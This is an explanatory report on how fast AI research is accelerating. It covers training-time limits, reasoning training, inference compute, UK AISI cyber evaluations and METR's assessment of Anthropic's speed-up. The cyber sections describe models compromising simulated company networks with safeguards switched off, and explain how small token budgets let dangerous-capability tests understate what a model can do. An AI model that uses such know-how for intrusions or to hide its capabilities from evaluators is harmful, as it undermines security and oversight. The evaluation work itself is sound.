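### Delay from training time

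Even a developer with plenty of chips has to wait for training to finish. If each generation of AI researchers has to train the next and training takes two months, there can be at most six generations a year. Forethought expects this to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, because developers can use efficiency gains to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for example, could cut a run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for a better model. If the first run took two months and each later run took a third as long as the one before, the whole series would finish within three months. If each run were only 10% shorter than the one before, the series would take 20 months. The delay therefore depends on how large an efficiency gain each generation finds, which is also the question in the argument about experiments.

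Adding chips doesn't always produce results sooner. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. Extra chips allow more runs at the same time, but shortening each run takes better technology, such as faster chips. Research is also partly sequential, because the result of one experiment often determines what to try next.

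Coordination is another limit. A million AI researchers are useful only if they do different things and learn from one another's results. Copies of one model are easy to brief because they can start with the same knowledge and share their records, but they also tend to miss the same things. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that standard models ignore this limit by assuming that another doubling of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. These models' conclusions still hold if the ability to divide up research improves as fast as the supply of researchers grows, but if it improves more slowly, an explosion would come later or not at all. We can't tell from past growth rates which will happen, because the supply of researchers has never grown fast enough to test the limit.

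### Observations that would separate the views

The most direct test would be to give some research teams more compute and others more AI labour, and compare their progress. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ. The increases would have to be large. With ten times the labour, a Cobb-Douglas model predicts a gain of 3.5× and a model with a σ of 0.7 predicts 2.4×, a difference that noise could easily hide. With 100 times the labour, the predicted gains are 13× and 3.7×.

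Company budgets could provide evidence without any experiment. If the Cobb-Douglas form is right, labour's share of research spending should stay the same as AI makes labour cheaper. If σ is 0.7 and the shares start equal, labour's share should fall to about 27% once labour is ten times more plentiful, with the rest going to compute for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) asks AI companies to publish how they divide research spending among people, data, experimental compute and the inference that AI researchers use. One year of figures would help estimate α, and several years of figures would help estimate σ.

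Outsiders can run smaller tests, for example on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Trammell suggests having increasing numbers of AI agents work on it for a fixed period to see when additional agents start to duplicate each other's work. METR (2026) has begun to measure how much human labour, AI tokens and experimental compute it takes to make progress on the speedrun. It estimates very roughly that each further 1% improvement takes $2,500 worth of human labour. In preliminary trials costing more than $10,000, agents were more cost-effective than people only up to a budget somewhere between $0 and $3,000.

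The speedrun uses very small models, so it can measure the returns to labour when experiments need little compute, but not whether its lessons carry over to large models. To test that, a developer would have to run a sample of techniques at full size, including ones that had failed in small tests, and publish how often the small tests correctly predicted the full-size results.

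## Training for reasoning, and more computation at the time of use

The limits on experiments affect how fast developers can improve a model before release. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, users have also been able to get much better results from a finished model by letting it compute for longer. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers made this possible, and measured progress sped up at around the same time.

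### Learning from checkable answers

The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The developer gives a model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics question with a known result or a coding task with automatic tests. The model writes many attempts, each consisting of a chain of thought (its intermediate steps) and an answer. The program marks the answers, and the training algorithm makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. A simple version weights each attempt by

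weight = reward for the attempt − average reward on that problem

Suppose a model attempts a problem 16 times, earning 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one, and gets 4 right. The average reward is 0.25, and subtracting it from each attempt's reward gives each success a weight of +0.75 and each failure a weight of −0.25. If all 16 attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so developers need problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

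A model can learn to reason without being shown how. Attempts in which it checks intermediate results or goes back after a mistake succeed more often, so training makes those habits more common, and the chains of thought tend to grow. Longer chains need more inference compute because the model runs once for every token it writes.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) distinguishes two ways of using that compute. One is to run several short attempts in parallel. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 5%, 45 attempts give a 90% chance, but someone still has to recognise the attempt that worked. The other is to run a single long attempt, which can solve problems that no short attempt could, because the model can build on earlier steps and fix its mistakes.

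Training for reasoning and using more computation at the time of use both work best where a model can check its own work. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising token budgets from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. On HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

### How much faster the frontier moved

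Epoch AI first measured the change using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 set a new record on the ECI. It fitted two connected straight lines to the records and tried 5,000 possible dates for the point where they meet.

| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier rate, ECI points a year | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Later rate, ECI points a year | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
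| Speed-up | 1.85× | 1.3× to 3.1× |
| Date of change | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

The whole interval for the date of the change falls before the first reasoning models came out, but they could still be the cause, because lines that have to meet can't represent a sudden jump. Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to the 10 record-setting non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and the 13 record-setting reasoning models from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, which gave the rates of 6 and 14 points a year. The reasoning line starts in September 2024, 4.7 points above the other, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate. It would cross the non-reasoning line in February 2024 if extended backwards. A jump in September could therefore have led the first method to date the change several months too early.

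Some of the acceleration began earlier, though. Among non-reasoning models, the best score rose by about 3 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, then by about 11 points a year until GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Long chains of thought can't directly explain this speed-up, because these models didn't use them, but better data or the size of GPT-4.5 might. The evidence is only suggestive, because GPT-4's score is uncertain by about 5 points either way.

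In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI tested eight kinds of curve by fitting each to early data and checking how well it predicted later results. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best across three measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures. We can therefore be more confident that progress sped up than that it did so in a single step.

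A fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and no external tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on this kind of setting. The result fits the view that reasoning training and inference compute caused the speed-up on the other three measures, but Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data for comparison. Those three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where programs can grade the answers. Abilities that are harder to grade may not have improved as quickly.

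### Beyond the budgets used in training

A model trained to reason at length may not benefit from reasoning for longer than it did in training. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, imagines a model that never wrote more than 100,000 tokens on a problem during training. Extra tokens might improve its answers only up to that length, or they might keep helping at a million tokens or even a billion. Tillman calls the second case compute extrapolation. Tillman thinks o1 and R1, an early reasoning model from DeepSeek, stopped benefiting from extra tokens at about their training maximum. In this account, developers began to master compute extrapolation only in the year before November 2026, and perhaps only in some fields.

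The longest attempt in training would be a poor reference point, because a model learns little from a single unusually long task. Tillman instead uses N, chosen so that 99% of training compute went to tasks that each used N or less. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which extra compute stops helping. The slope, p, compares the gains beyond N with the earlier trend:

performance at X = f(N) + p × (f(X) − f(N))

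Here X is the compute used on a task and f is a curve fitted to results below N. Suppose the success rate had been rising by 10 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute and was 50% at N. If it reaches 57% at 10N, where the trend predicts 60%, p is 0.7. If it stays at 50%, the model has no compute extrapolation and p is zero. Tillman expects both the ceiling and the slope to improve as developers get better at managing long contexts and coordinating many agents.

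Public results are consistent with compute extrapolation but don't prove it. AISI found that the latest models' success on cyber tasks was still rising at budgets above 100 million tokens. It also cites MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark on which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on that benchmark and made progress that earlier models could not. Developers probably did little training at a billion tokens per task, but they don't publish how many tokens per task they trained with, so outsiders can't tell how far these runs exceeded that number.

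Compute extrapolation, in which a model keeps improving when given more computation per task than the maximum used in training, makes tests for dangerous capabilities harder to interpret. If a model stops improving at that maximum, its developer can test it at that level and be fairly confident that a richer user won't get much more out of it. But when a model keeps improving, a failed test shows only that it could not do the task within the budget tested. That result can become outdated even if the model doesn't change, because falling prices let more people afford larger budgets.

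METR (2026) suggests reporting a plain score when extra spending barely changes it, and a measure that accounts for spending when extra spending raises the score a lot. AISI recommends publishing a curve of performance against budget, and treating the last point as a lower bound if the curve is still rising. AISI is also trying to predict high-budget results from cheaper runs, because large tests are expensive. The median run in one of its recent tests cost $168. At that price, running a model six times on each of 100 tasks would cost about $100,000.

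### Cyber capability and the token budget

In AISI's cyber tests, models solved more tasks when they had larger token budgets. The main suite consists of narrow tasks with a definite solution. Models solved about 8% of these tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million.

Tasks that take a skilled person longer also take a model more tokens to solve. For each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 METR software tasks, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens, and found that tokens grew roughly as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and evaluators may mistake a lack of tokens for a lack of ability. AISI also roughly estimates that a minute's work takes thousands of tokens, an hour's takes millions and a week's takes billions. These estimates rise faster than the fitted relationship,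 so neither is a safe basis for estimating how many tokens much longer tasks need.

The token budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber time horizons were doubling every 8 months, then revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026. The newer figure is based on the length of task that models complete with 80% reliability on a budget of 2.5 million tokens. When AISI raised the budget to 50 million, the trend for models released over the past year became about 60% steeper, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. A 60% steeper trend would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9.

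At the current frontier, the larger budget raises the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. At one doubling every 4.7 months, the small-budget horizon would take about 13 months to grow that much. An evaluator who tested only with the small budget could therefore report that a threshold was more than a year away when the model had already crossed it.

AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to compromise from start to finish. One, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company network and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. No model completed the range with a budget below 30 million tokens.

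AISI then built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports results from the hardest one, a better-defended network with no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the costs and times.

| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
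| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |

The test conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. Public users of GPT-6.2 Astra face its safeguards. People can run downloadable models without any safeguards, but those models are some months behind in cyber capability. Twelve successes don't establish perfect reliability, since a model that succeeds 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. The jump from no successes to success in every completed run is still far too large to be chance, and AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both Astra models.

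These results also depend on the budget. If AISI had stopped every run at $168, GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded only about half the time. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show only that it could not compromise the network with the budget it had.

A larger budget can't fully explain the improvement, because GPT-6.2 Astra matched GPT-6 Astra's results at about 40% of the cost. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, also reports a large difference between model generations. Success on Irregular's easy challenges rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra, and success on its hard challenges rose from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of individual tasks, depending on the suite.

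### Compute or a new technique?

Someone who thinks compute drives progress can cite all this as evidence. Performance rises with the number of tokens used, producing tokens takes chips, and reinforcement learning is a growing part of training compute. Epoch AI still describes progress as "dominated by scale". On this view, reasoning models moved some of the important compute from training to use.

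The opposing view is that extra tokens helped much less until developers trained models to use them. GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same pretraining loss but very different capability scores, and newer models gain more than older ones from the same increase in inference budget. If this view is right, the training technique determines how much inference compute helps.

AISI's estimates of cyber time horizons allow a rough comparison of the two contributions.

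| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent model | 40 minutes | 4 hours |
| Current frontier | 2 hours | 14 hours |

Moving from the recent model on the small budget to the current frontier model on the large one makes the horizon 21 times longer. If we raise the budget first, the budget contributes 6× and the better model 3.5×. In the reverse order, the model contributes 3× and the budget 7×. On a log scale, inference compute accounts for 59% of the gain in the first order and 64% in the second. AISI chose a twentyfold increase in budget, and a smaller increase would have given the model a larger share.

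Both answers are partly right, as they were for the Transformer, which also made extra compute more valuable. The new technique better explains why progress sped up in 2024, since chips had been getting cheaper and more plentiful for years. Compute matters more for what a user can do with a given model and how many users can do it at once.

The distinction also affects how long the faster pace can last. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Popst suggests that the acceleration may be temporary, because developers are scaling up expensive methods from a very low starting point. The same might be true of later speed-ups, such as the one at Anthropic. In AISI's cyber tests, 20 times as many tokens made the frontier horizon seven times longer. At the same rate of return, another sevenfold increase would take 1 billion tokens per task, and the one after that 20 billion. Token budgets can't keep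 growing that quickly for long unless the price of a token falls almost as fast. Better training could sustain progress without such large budgets, as GPT-6.2 Astra's lower costs suggest, but only if developers keep finding improvements.

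## AI doing AI research, and the speed-up at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy contains an acceleration threshold that depends partly on what is driving the company's progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the July 2026 version. To cross the threshold, Anthropic must observe or expect its overall capabilities improving at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to its research. It must also be plausible that the doubling comes from AI automating that research, rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

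Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its research rose towards a factor of 2 during 2026. In April it wrote that AI's contribution to its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, was "well short of" a sustained doubling. In the public version of its August Risk Report, it described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic was less sure. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

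METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97×. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models as of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR (2026) had been more critical of the previous report, from February, objecting that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey, counted a missing answer as a "no", and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before fully automating it.

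### What METR found

The main outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It did not test the unreleased models, and Anthropic could turn down its requests.

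Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3× or 3×. METR could publish only one part of the evidence, the growth since October 2025 of AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index.

| Analysis | Growth of AECI relative to the earlier rate |
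|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about benchmark difficulty | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |

A 1.9× acceleration means that Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress, at its earlier pace, in one year. But the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and the result also depends on assumptions about benchmark difficulty. A model that begins to solve the hardest benchmarks has made a large advance if they are far harder than the rest, but a small one if they are only slightly harder. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the index alone cannot rule out an acceleration as small as 1.1×.

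METR offers two interpretations of the 1.4× figure. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their AECI scores suggested, in which case 1.9× is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers, so that including other developers' models distorts the comparison.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the unreleased models continue along the steeper line, which rules out a single jump at Mythos with no other change in pace. The released models alone would leave that explanation open. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7×, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9×. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) replotted the data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. Two of the unreleased models are, in dprkay's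 reading, versions of released ones, which would make them weaker confirmation than separate models.

The measured speed-up also depends on the baseline. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger. The policy compares the current pace with the fastest pace Anthropic sustained earlier, not with an average. If that pace was, say, 20% above the average, the 1.9× figure falls to about 1.6×.

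METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. This counts against the suggestion in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* that Mythos owed its gains to an unusually large training run and that later models would fall back towards the old pace. METR thought that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. That figure is subjective, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on one. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

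*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that METR's figures imply a 1.7× speed-up from AI alone. (On a log scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or 1.74.) Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold therefore depends partly on how one reads the policy. Cotra thinks it has, because the overall pace has doubled and AI is plausibly the main reason. If the policy instead requires AI to double the pace by itself, the overall speed-up would need to reach about 2.4×.

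Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including most of METR's reasons for the 80% figure. It told METR that it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. METR also cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the argument.

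METR's judgment is worth taking seriously partly because its conclusion surprised informed observers. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected only 1.15× to 1.3× for the year. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, Lifland and colleagues put the probability of a speed-up from AI of 1.7× or more by November at under 4%.

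### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, estimates how much more productive they would have to be.

If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, all of the acceleration has to come from software. Suppose that in a normal year training compute supplies one unit of progress and software supplies two. To double the total from three units to six while compute still supplies one, software must supply five, or 2.5 times its usual rate. If compute and software normally supply half each, software has to improve three times as fast as usual. Cotra uses a range of 2× to 3× to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it.

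Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a Cobb-Douglas model that gives labour and experimental compute equal weight, the speed of software progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must be 4 to 9 times as productive to make progress 2 to 3 times as fast.

The final step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. In normal times, hiring and growth in compute roughly offset the rising difficulty. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep growing faster to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months, the necessary increase in labour is about tenfold.

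The earlier example, in which research inputs grow 2.5× a year to sustain normal progress, gives a similar answer. Six months at twice the normal speed uses up an extra six months' worth of ideas, so research input must be 2 × 2.5^0.5, or about 3.2, times its normal level. If the whole increase comes from labour, labour must be 3.2², or about 10, times as productive.

But the labour productivity required rises quickly the longer the speed-up lasts. Keeping software progress at 2.5 times its normal speed for a full year would take labour about 100 times as productive, and nobody at Anthropic reports a gain that large. On this model, AI labour alone can't have sustained the faster pace for the whole year since October 2025. Either something else contributed, as METR believes happened in late 2025, or good ideas became easier to find.

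Cotra notes that tenfold is close to what Anthropic's employees report. In informal Slack polls in October, they indicated by emoji vote that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treats the result as very loose evidence. Such reports have been wrong before. In a METR experiment in early 2025, open-source programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

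Cotra's arithmetic also requires a speed-up of everything respondents do, and probably not everyone answering such a poll has that in mind. By Redwood Research's test, a fourfold gain means that a company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having all its technical staff work four times as fast without AI help. When Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain in the spring, Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that the gain was fourfold by that definition.

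### What eight times as much code implies

Records of work avoid some of the problems with asking people. *When AI builds itself* reported that Anthropic's engineers were each producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI wrote much of it. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what an eightfold increase would mean for research, though some colleagues disagree with his note.

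If, as in the earlier example, coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else, each researcher's output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.8. This figure depends little on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results, because researchers would change how they spend their time.

| Elasticity of substitution between code and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time spent on code | Gain in researcher output |
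|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

If code is a poor substitute for other research work, researchers have little use for more of it. They would have produced eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast, and they would have spent the time saved on other work. If code is a good substitute, they would have moved most of their time into coding, so a much smaller gain in code per hour would explain the eightfold increase. Output rises a little under threefold in both cases.

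A bigger problem is that a line of code may now be worth less. AI probably helps most with low-stakes code, and allowing for this lowers the estimate to between 2.3× and 2.7×. AI also tends to write more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 experiment, programmers wrote an estimated 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though that figure is very uncertain. Correcting for this as well lowers the estimate to between 1.8× and 2.1×. Researchers may also build tools they would not have bothered to write by hand, or spend more time on code because it has become fun.

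The 2.8× estimate assumes that AI helps only with code, which could make it too low rather than too high. If AI also made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as productive, the estimate would rise to 3.2×. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5×.

Under Greenblatt's formula, a 2.8× gain in labour speeds up software progress by about 1.8× (2.8^0.55), and doubling the pace would take a 3.5× gain. Kwa's estimate is therefore compatible with Anthropic's view in the spring that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace of progress. The estimate also applies to a period several months before the one METR assessed, and code output per person was rising fast, from 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

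Even so, coding is unlikely to account for a tenfold gain. If code output kept rising as it did between the first two quarters of 2026, it would be about 15 times the old level by the end of the year, which implies a gain of 3.9×. To reach tenfold, AI would also have to make everything else researchers do nearly seven times as productive. Anthropic wrote in April that AI was speeding up the execution of engineering work far more than research judgment. The company's other figures are also mostly about engineering. For example, a recurring test reported by Tom's Hardware measures how much models can speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the original speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster in April 2026. That is a large improvement on one kind of task, but the test doesn't measure how often slow code held researchers back.

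### More compute for research

The gap between Kwa's 2.5× and Cotra's 10× would be smaller if Anthropic had also given its researchers more compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it had a strong incentive to, because researchers who can implement more ideas have more to test, so each additional chip produces more. In the Cobb-Douglas model, if compute has a constant price, a company whose researchers become K times as productive should also use K times as much R&D compute.

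The exponents then determine how much of the acceleration is due to labour and how much to R&D compute. Greenblatt's values give 55% to labour and 45% to R&D compute. METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI, and splitting that 80% in the same proportions leaves 44% for AI and 36% for R&D compute. Other causes still account for the remaining 20%. On a log scale, 44% of a doubling is only a 1.36× speed-up.

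This would make the acceleration easier to reconcile with Kwa's estimate. Making software progress 2.5 times as fast takes 5.3 times the labour if compute stays on its old trend, but only 2.5 times if R&D compute also rises by a factor of 2.5. These figures ignore the rising difficulty of finding ideas. METR does not say it has ruled out a rise in R&D compute; its confident conclusion was about training compute. Trying far more ideas, as the researcher described, also uses more compute.

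But Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, and a company can't always get as many chips as it wants. It has to buy them in a tight market or take them from training runs and paying customers. If researchers became four times as productive but R&D compute rose only 1.5× above its trend, labour would get 80% of the joint credit instead of 55%.

Public spending data suggest that a large rise in R&D compute above its trend would have been difficult, though not impossible. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, Epoch AI) reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. This figure includes the cost of serving customers. Growth of 4× a year was already part of the old trend, so it can't explain why progress sped up. If R&D compute had been growing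 at the same rate as the total, it would have had to grow tenfold in a year to end up 2.5× above its trend. Unless total compute also grew unusually fast, research's share would have had to rise 2.5-fold, which is possible only from a starting share of 40% or less. For comparison, research and training took nearly three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024.

In Tadepalli's account, Anthropic adds R&D compute only because AI has made it more useful, so in one sense AI caused the whole 80%. The division into 44% and 36% shows how much each input adds directly. A regulator needs that division to judge what a limit on R&D compute would achieve, and Tadepalli argues that it makes such limits look more attractive. Anthropic's policy excludes acceleration that comes from compute, but it doesn't specify how to treat compute that the company added in response to AI.

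### A late gain from reasoning training

Another explanation, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), attributes much less of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist added it to this running thread after METR published its assessment. The roughly twofold acceleration of 2024, when reasoning models arrived, occurred mostly in OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's showed no such change at the time. Progress in Anthropic's models accelerated in late 2025, also by about 2×, and the change is visible in Epoch AI's public index without internal data.

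Each company therefore sped up only once. If reasoning training had doubled everyone's pace and AI research had later doubled it again, Anthropic should now be moving at about four times its original pace. Nobody credits AI agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. So nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's acceleration couldn't also have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, about a year later.

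This account would help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4× when METR includes other developers' models, since those models were already improving faster during the baseline period. It also fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered a lot in late 2025.

This account's main weakness is timing. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the change in trend. For the account to be right, Anthropic must have taken most of that year to reach a scale of reinforcement learning that OpenAI had reached much earlier. That is plausible, but outsiders don't know how much compute either company used for reinforcement learning. METR, which saw some of Anthropic's internal figures on it, still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI.

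Anthropic's faster pace has lasted, but this doesn't help us choose between the two explanations, because OpenAI's faster pace also lasted after 2024. The explanations differ more in what should happen next. If reasoning training caused the change, Anthropic should continue at roughly its new pace, or slow down as gains from scaling up reinforcement learning become more expensive. If AI research caused it, better models should speed up the research that produces their successors, and the pace should keep rising unless ideas become harder to find just as quickly. One year of noisy scores isn't enough to tell whether the new pace is steady or still rising.

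The speed-up could still be a cause for concern even if AI did not produce it. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. If labour did not rise much, then Anthropic got more progress than expected from its research effort, and the last stage is stronger than people thought. That would make an intelligence explosion more likely once AI did automate research. This argument is weaker if the gains from reasoning training were a one-off.

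Davidson also argues that a doubling rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks. This holds only if labour caused the doubling, and even then it rules out few of those claims. Under the fivefold ceiling discussed earlier, software progress would still be 2.5 times as fast if labour were 12 times as productive. Only a lower ceiling, such as the 2.3× that comes from giving compute more weight, would be incompatible with that speed-up.

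### The data that would separate these explanations

Anthropic has begun to publish some of the information outsiders would need. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how developers divide their compute. It also includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

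The share of research tasks that AI performs is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. If AI takes over half of all tasks but researchers were mostly waiting for the other half, progress barely speeds up. Anthropic's division of compute would be a more useful measure if the company published it as a series going back to early 2024 and separated R&D from final training runs and inference. If R&D compute stayed on its old trend after October 2025, Tadepalli's explanation would fail. If it rose far above the trend, the share of the speed-up attributed directly to AI would have to come down. To protect commercial secrets, Anthropic could publish each quarter's figure relative to October 2025 instead of the actual amounts.

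To test nostalgebraist's explanation, Anthropic could report how much compute each model's reinforcement learning used, and how the same base model scored before and after that training. If nearly all of the extra improvement since October 2025 appeared in that stage, and its compute rose steeply at the same time, reasoning training would be the better explanation. If base models also began to improve faster, reasoning training could not fully explain the speed-up.

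METR found it especially useful to know when most employees got access to each internal model. Publishing those dates would allow another check on whether AI is driving progress. If it is, the pace should rise some months after a much better model reaches the staff, even if the company never releases it. Speed-ups from hiring or new chips would follow a different schedule.

Randomised trials like those Whitfill and Wu plan would be more convincing than any of these records. METR tried the obvious design, comparing programmers working with and without AI, but it is no longer practical because too many programmers were unwilling to give AI up. A company could instead give some randomly chosen research teams a new internal model a few weeks before the others, and see whether those teams produced more of the improvements that later went into a full-sized training run.

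## The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

Base models started improving faster in 2026, at least at OpenAI. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning or the computation a model uses to answer, so neither can explain the change. Unless the measurement is misleading, the remaining possible explanations are larger training runs, better algorithms or data, and AI-assisted research.

### OpenAI's record

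On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI base models on a fixed sample of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the best recent models. At these values, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, and GPT-4 gave it 40%. A log-perplexity of 0.76 corresponds to 47%.

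Pachocki also argues that new abilities appear at particular levels of loss. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. But OpenAI linked 0.76 to mathematics only after seeing the results. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

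OpenAI's models show that pretraining loss alone doesn't determine what a finished model can do. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 with nearly the same loss. Mowshowitz infers that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Loss began to fall with GPT-5.3.

### How unusual the break is

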